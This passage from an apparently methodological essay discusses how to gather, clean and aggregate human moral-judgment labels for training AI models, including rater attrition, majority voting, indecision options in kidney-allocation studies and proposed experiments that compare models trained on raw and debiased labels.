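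Changes in an irrelevant factor's effect are harder to detect, because the project has to compare two differences. If the governor's party shifts verdicts by 30 points in one group and 20 in the other, detecting the 10-point change takes nearly 1,500 verdicts per group. The blind choice requires about 200 pairs of conflicting verdicts to detect a 60% preference for the debiased verdict. If 14% of verdicts change between rounds, raters have to give about 1,400 verdicts twice to produce that many conflicts.

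All these figures assume independent verdicts. But a lenient rater tends to accept many cases, so her twentieth verdict adds less information than a new rater's first. The correction for group discussions works here too. If each rater gives m verdicts, the project has to multiply the required number of verdicts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between verdicts from the same rater. With 20 verdicts each and a ρ of 0.1, the 1,560 verdicts become about 4,500, from 226 raters. Even if each rater judged thousands of cases, the project would still need at least 156 raters. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, an experiment on labeling hate speech, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 raters judge up to 50 tweets each and allowed for the clustering of verdicts by rater in their statistical tests.

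### Who is lost during cleaning

A cleaning procedure can change the labels by removing people, just as a writing requirement can by making them quit. *Understanding, Trusting, and Applying Scientific Insights to Improve Your Health* describes a US health survey that began with 1,066 people. Before the end, 143 dropped out, and the researchers removed another 218 for failing at least two of three attention checks. The 705 who remained were considerably older than those who failed (d = 0.63) and had slightly higher incomes (d = 0.16), but did not differ reliably in gender or education. The dropouts left before giving their age or income, so the researchers could not tell how they differed.

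Long procedures may lose more participants than attention checks do. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, 183 people failed the checks, but 823 passed them and completed fewer than three sessions.

Suppose half of a project's raters are under 40 and accept the governor's districts 60% of the time, while older raters accept them 40% of the time. If an attention check removes 40% of the younger raters and 10% of the older ones, acceptance falls from 50% to 48%. The project can restore the balance by giving the remaining younger raters more weight, but this works only if they judge like the younger raters who failed the check. The project should therefore record everyone's age and politics at the start, along with a few ordinary verdicts.

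*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three methods of removing spammers, people who aren't really doing the task. On subjective questions, most spammers' labels looked much like good raters' labels, and the spammers who were easy to identify tended to answer in a fixed pattern. A filter that removes erratic or dissenting raters can therefore keep the spammers and lose honest people with minority opinions. It is safer to remove raters for getting simple facts about a case wrong than for giving unusual verdicts.

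### Keeping the split in the labels

Majority voting can erase a minority view even if no raters are removed. Suppose 20% of raters think people must always help a brother with tuition, and the other 80% disagree. With many raters per case, the majority label will reject the duty every time. With only three, the minority will win by chance in about 10% of cases, and a sincere moral view will look like a 10% error rate. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) cites earlier research showing that majority labels can systematically underrepresent minority annotators. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that agreement scores can make this worse, because a project can raise its score by removing the people who disagree.

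The simplest alternative is to record the distribution of verdicts. If 80% of raters accept an act, the model learns to predict 80% instead of "acceptable." Noise still has to come out first, because slips pull every split toward 50%. If each answer has a 13% chance of being a slip, a true split of 80 to 20 will look like 72 to 28. Analysts who know the slip rate e from repeated questions can recover the true share:

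true share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

A distribution doesn't show whether the same people are in the minority each time. To capture that, analysts can fit a separate model to each rater, as Keswani and colleagues did, and then decide openly how to combine the predictions. This takes many answers per person, and the benefit depends on how much people disagree. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) compared individual models with a shared model trained on everyone's labels. When 21 people judged whether a character in a simple farming game behaved respectfully, the individual models were right 59% of the time and the shared model 48%, no better than chance. On Moral Machine cases, judged by nine people who agreed more with one another, the figures were 79% and 77%. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters who tend to agree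 and models each group's perspective.

### Letting raters stay undecided

A single rater may also be conflicted. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people choosing which patient should get a kidney changed their opinions as they went along and had limited confidence in their judgments without more information. If raters can only answer Patient A or Patient B, the labels don't record this uncertainty.

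*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), an early study, measured how forced choices hide indecision. It asked participants 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. Of these participants, 62 could choose to flip a coin and 60 had to pick a patient. The first group chose the coin flip 30% of the time. The more popular patient got 89% of this group's votes when coin flips were ignored, and 77% when each flip counted as half a vote for each patient. In the group that had to pick, the more popular patient got 83%.

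Neither rule reproduces the forced choices. To match them, about 71% of the coin flips would have to become votes for the more popular patient, so undecided people seem to lean one way without thinking that their leaning should decide who gets the kidney. In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, one patient has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when forced to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they had that option. A dataset of forced choices would make one extra drink a week look like a good reason to deny someone a kidney.

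In a larger study with 40 questions per person, the researchers compared several explanations of indecision. On one of them, people are undecided when the patients seem too similar. If d is the difference between the patients' scores and λ is a person's readiness to leave the matter open, then

P(undecided) = exp(λ) / (exp(λ) + exp(d) + exp(−d))

With a λ of 1, someone is undecided 58% of the time between equal patients and 27% of the time when the scores differ by 2. This model fit best for 29 of the 106 people who ever used the coin. For another 22, the best model was one in which people are undecided when both patients seem deserving. A general-purpose neural network was best for 30, but it doesn't explain why they hesitated. Since no single explanation fits everyone, a project should let raters say why they are undecided. It should also include a few easy cases to catch people who choose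 the undecided option to save effort.

Language models rarely use such an option. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's kidney choices with those of several models, all now well behind the frontier. On 14 questions without a coin-flip option, the less popular patient got 17% of people's choices but at most 6% of any model's over repeated runs. When the researchers added a coin flip, the models seldom chose it. They also seldom chose the option when it was reworded as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information."

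Dickerson and colleagues then trained four small models on 3,960 of the answers that McElfresh's team had collected with the coin option. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 45% of the remaining answers correctly to 66%. The models also began to flip coins, but over 60% of their flips were on cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the flips that people did make. This test is harsh because the models saw a description of the patients but not of the rater. If half of all raters would flip a coin on a case, no model can predict from the patients alone whether a particular rater will. A fairer test would check whether the model flips a coin about half the time on such cases.

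### What cleaned labels do to a trained model

No published study seems to have compared the behavior of models trained on raw moral labels with that of models trained on debiased ones. Experiments with other changes to the labeling procedure show that such changes can affect the model, though not always as expected.

Kern and colleagues randomly assigned their raters to five screen layouts and trained a separate language model on the labels from each. Raters marked 27% of tweets as hate speech when they judged hate speech and offensive language on one screen, and 34% when they judged all their tweets for hate speech before judging any for offensive language. The models' predictions also differed. But a model did no better on test labels from its own layout than on labels from the others, so the models had not simply learned the effects of their own layouts.

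Changing the question can matter more. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked some people whether a dog, a meal, an outfit or an online comment had certain features, and asked others whether it broke a rule against those features. The answers should match, but people were less willing to say that something broke the rule than to say it had the features. Models trained on the factual answers were harsher than people, and lost as much accuracy as if 20–40% of the training labels had been corrupted. However, the researchers measured accuracy against people's judgments about rule-breaking, which favored models trained on such judgments. Comparing raw and debiased moral labels would need a test that doesn't favor either set.

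Labels that look better can still produce a worse model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare routes in a simple delivery game whose correct scoring rules the researchers knew. They taught one group to compare the routes' total scores and another to compare how far each route fell short of the best possible play. Both groups' choices fit the rule they were taught more closely. Models trained on the best-play group's choices reached near-perfect behavior more often than models trained on a control group's choices, but models trained on the total-score group's choices did comparatively poorly. Each group had only ten people.

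The Moral Machine study by Blair and colleagues comes closest to testing reflection. A chatbot discussed driverless-car cases with nine people, guessed which features mattered to them and suggested others. A language model given the whole conversation predicted 65% of their later verdicts, compared with 53% when given only what they had said before reflecting. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the study, describes this comparison in more detail. Reflection may have helped people explain themselves, but the full conversation also contained more information. The chatbot's suggestions may also have shaped the verdicts, which people gave after the conversation. The study measured how well the model predicted each person's verdicts, not whether those verdicts became less biased.

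The missing experiment would extend the randomized comparison by training one copy of a model on the ordinary labels and another on the debiased labels, using the same cases and the same number of labels. Researchers would repeat the training several times, and also train models on two random halves of the ordinary labels, to see how much models differ by chance.

They would then test the models on new cases in which only an irrelevant factor changes, such as the governor's party or the wording. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) reports that a model trained on a set of short moral stories classified actions with 99.8% accuracy, but this fell to 77% when the descriptions hinted at a verdict. For example, "throwing away children's clothes" might become "throwing away clothes that could have gone to impoverished children." Fitzgerald concedes that such a change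 may also alter the facts a reader imagines, so separate raters should check that the versions are equivalent.

The researchers should also count how many of each model's verdicts are based on outcomes, because the debiasing procedure may have shifted the model's moral outlook without making it less sensitive to irrelevant factors. Finally, they should train one more model on ordinary labels that took as long to collect as the debiased set. If debiasing doubles the time per verdict, that model gets twice as many labels. The debiased labels are worth the extra time only if they still produce the better model.
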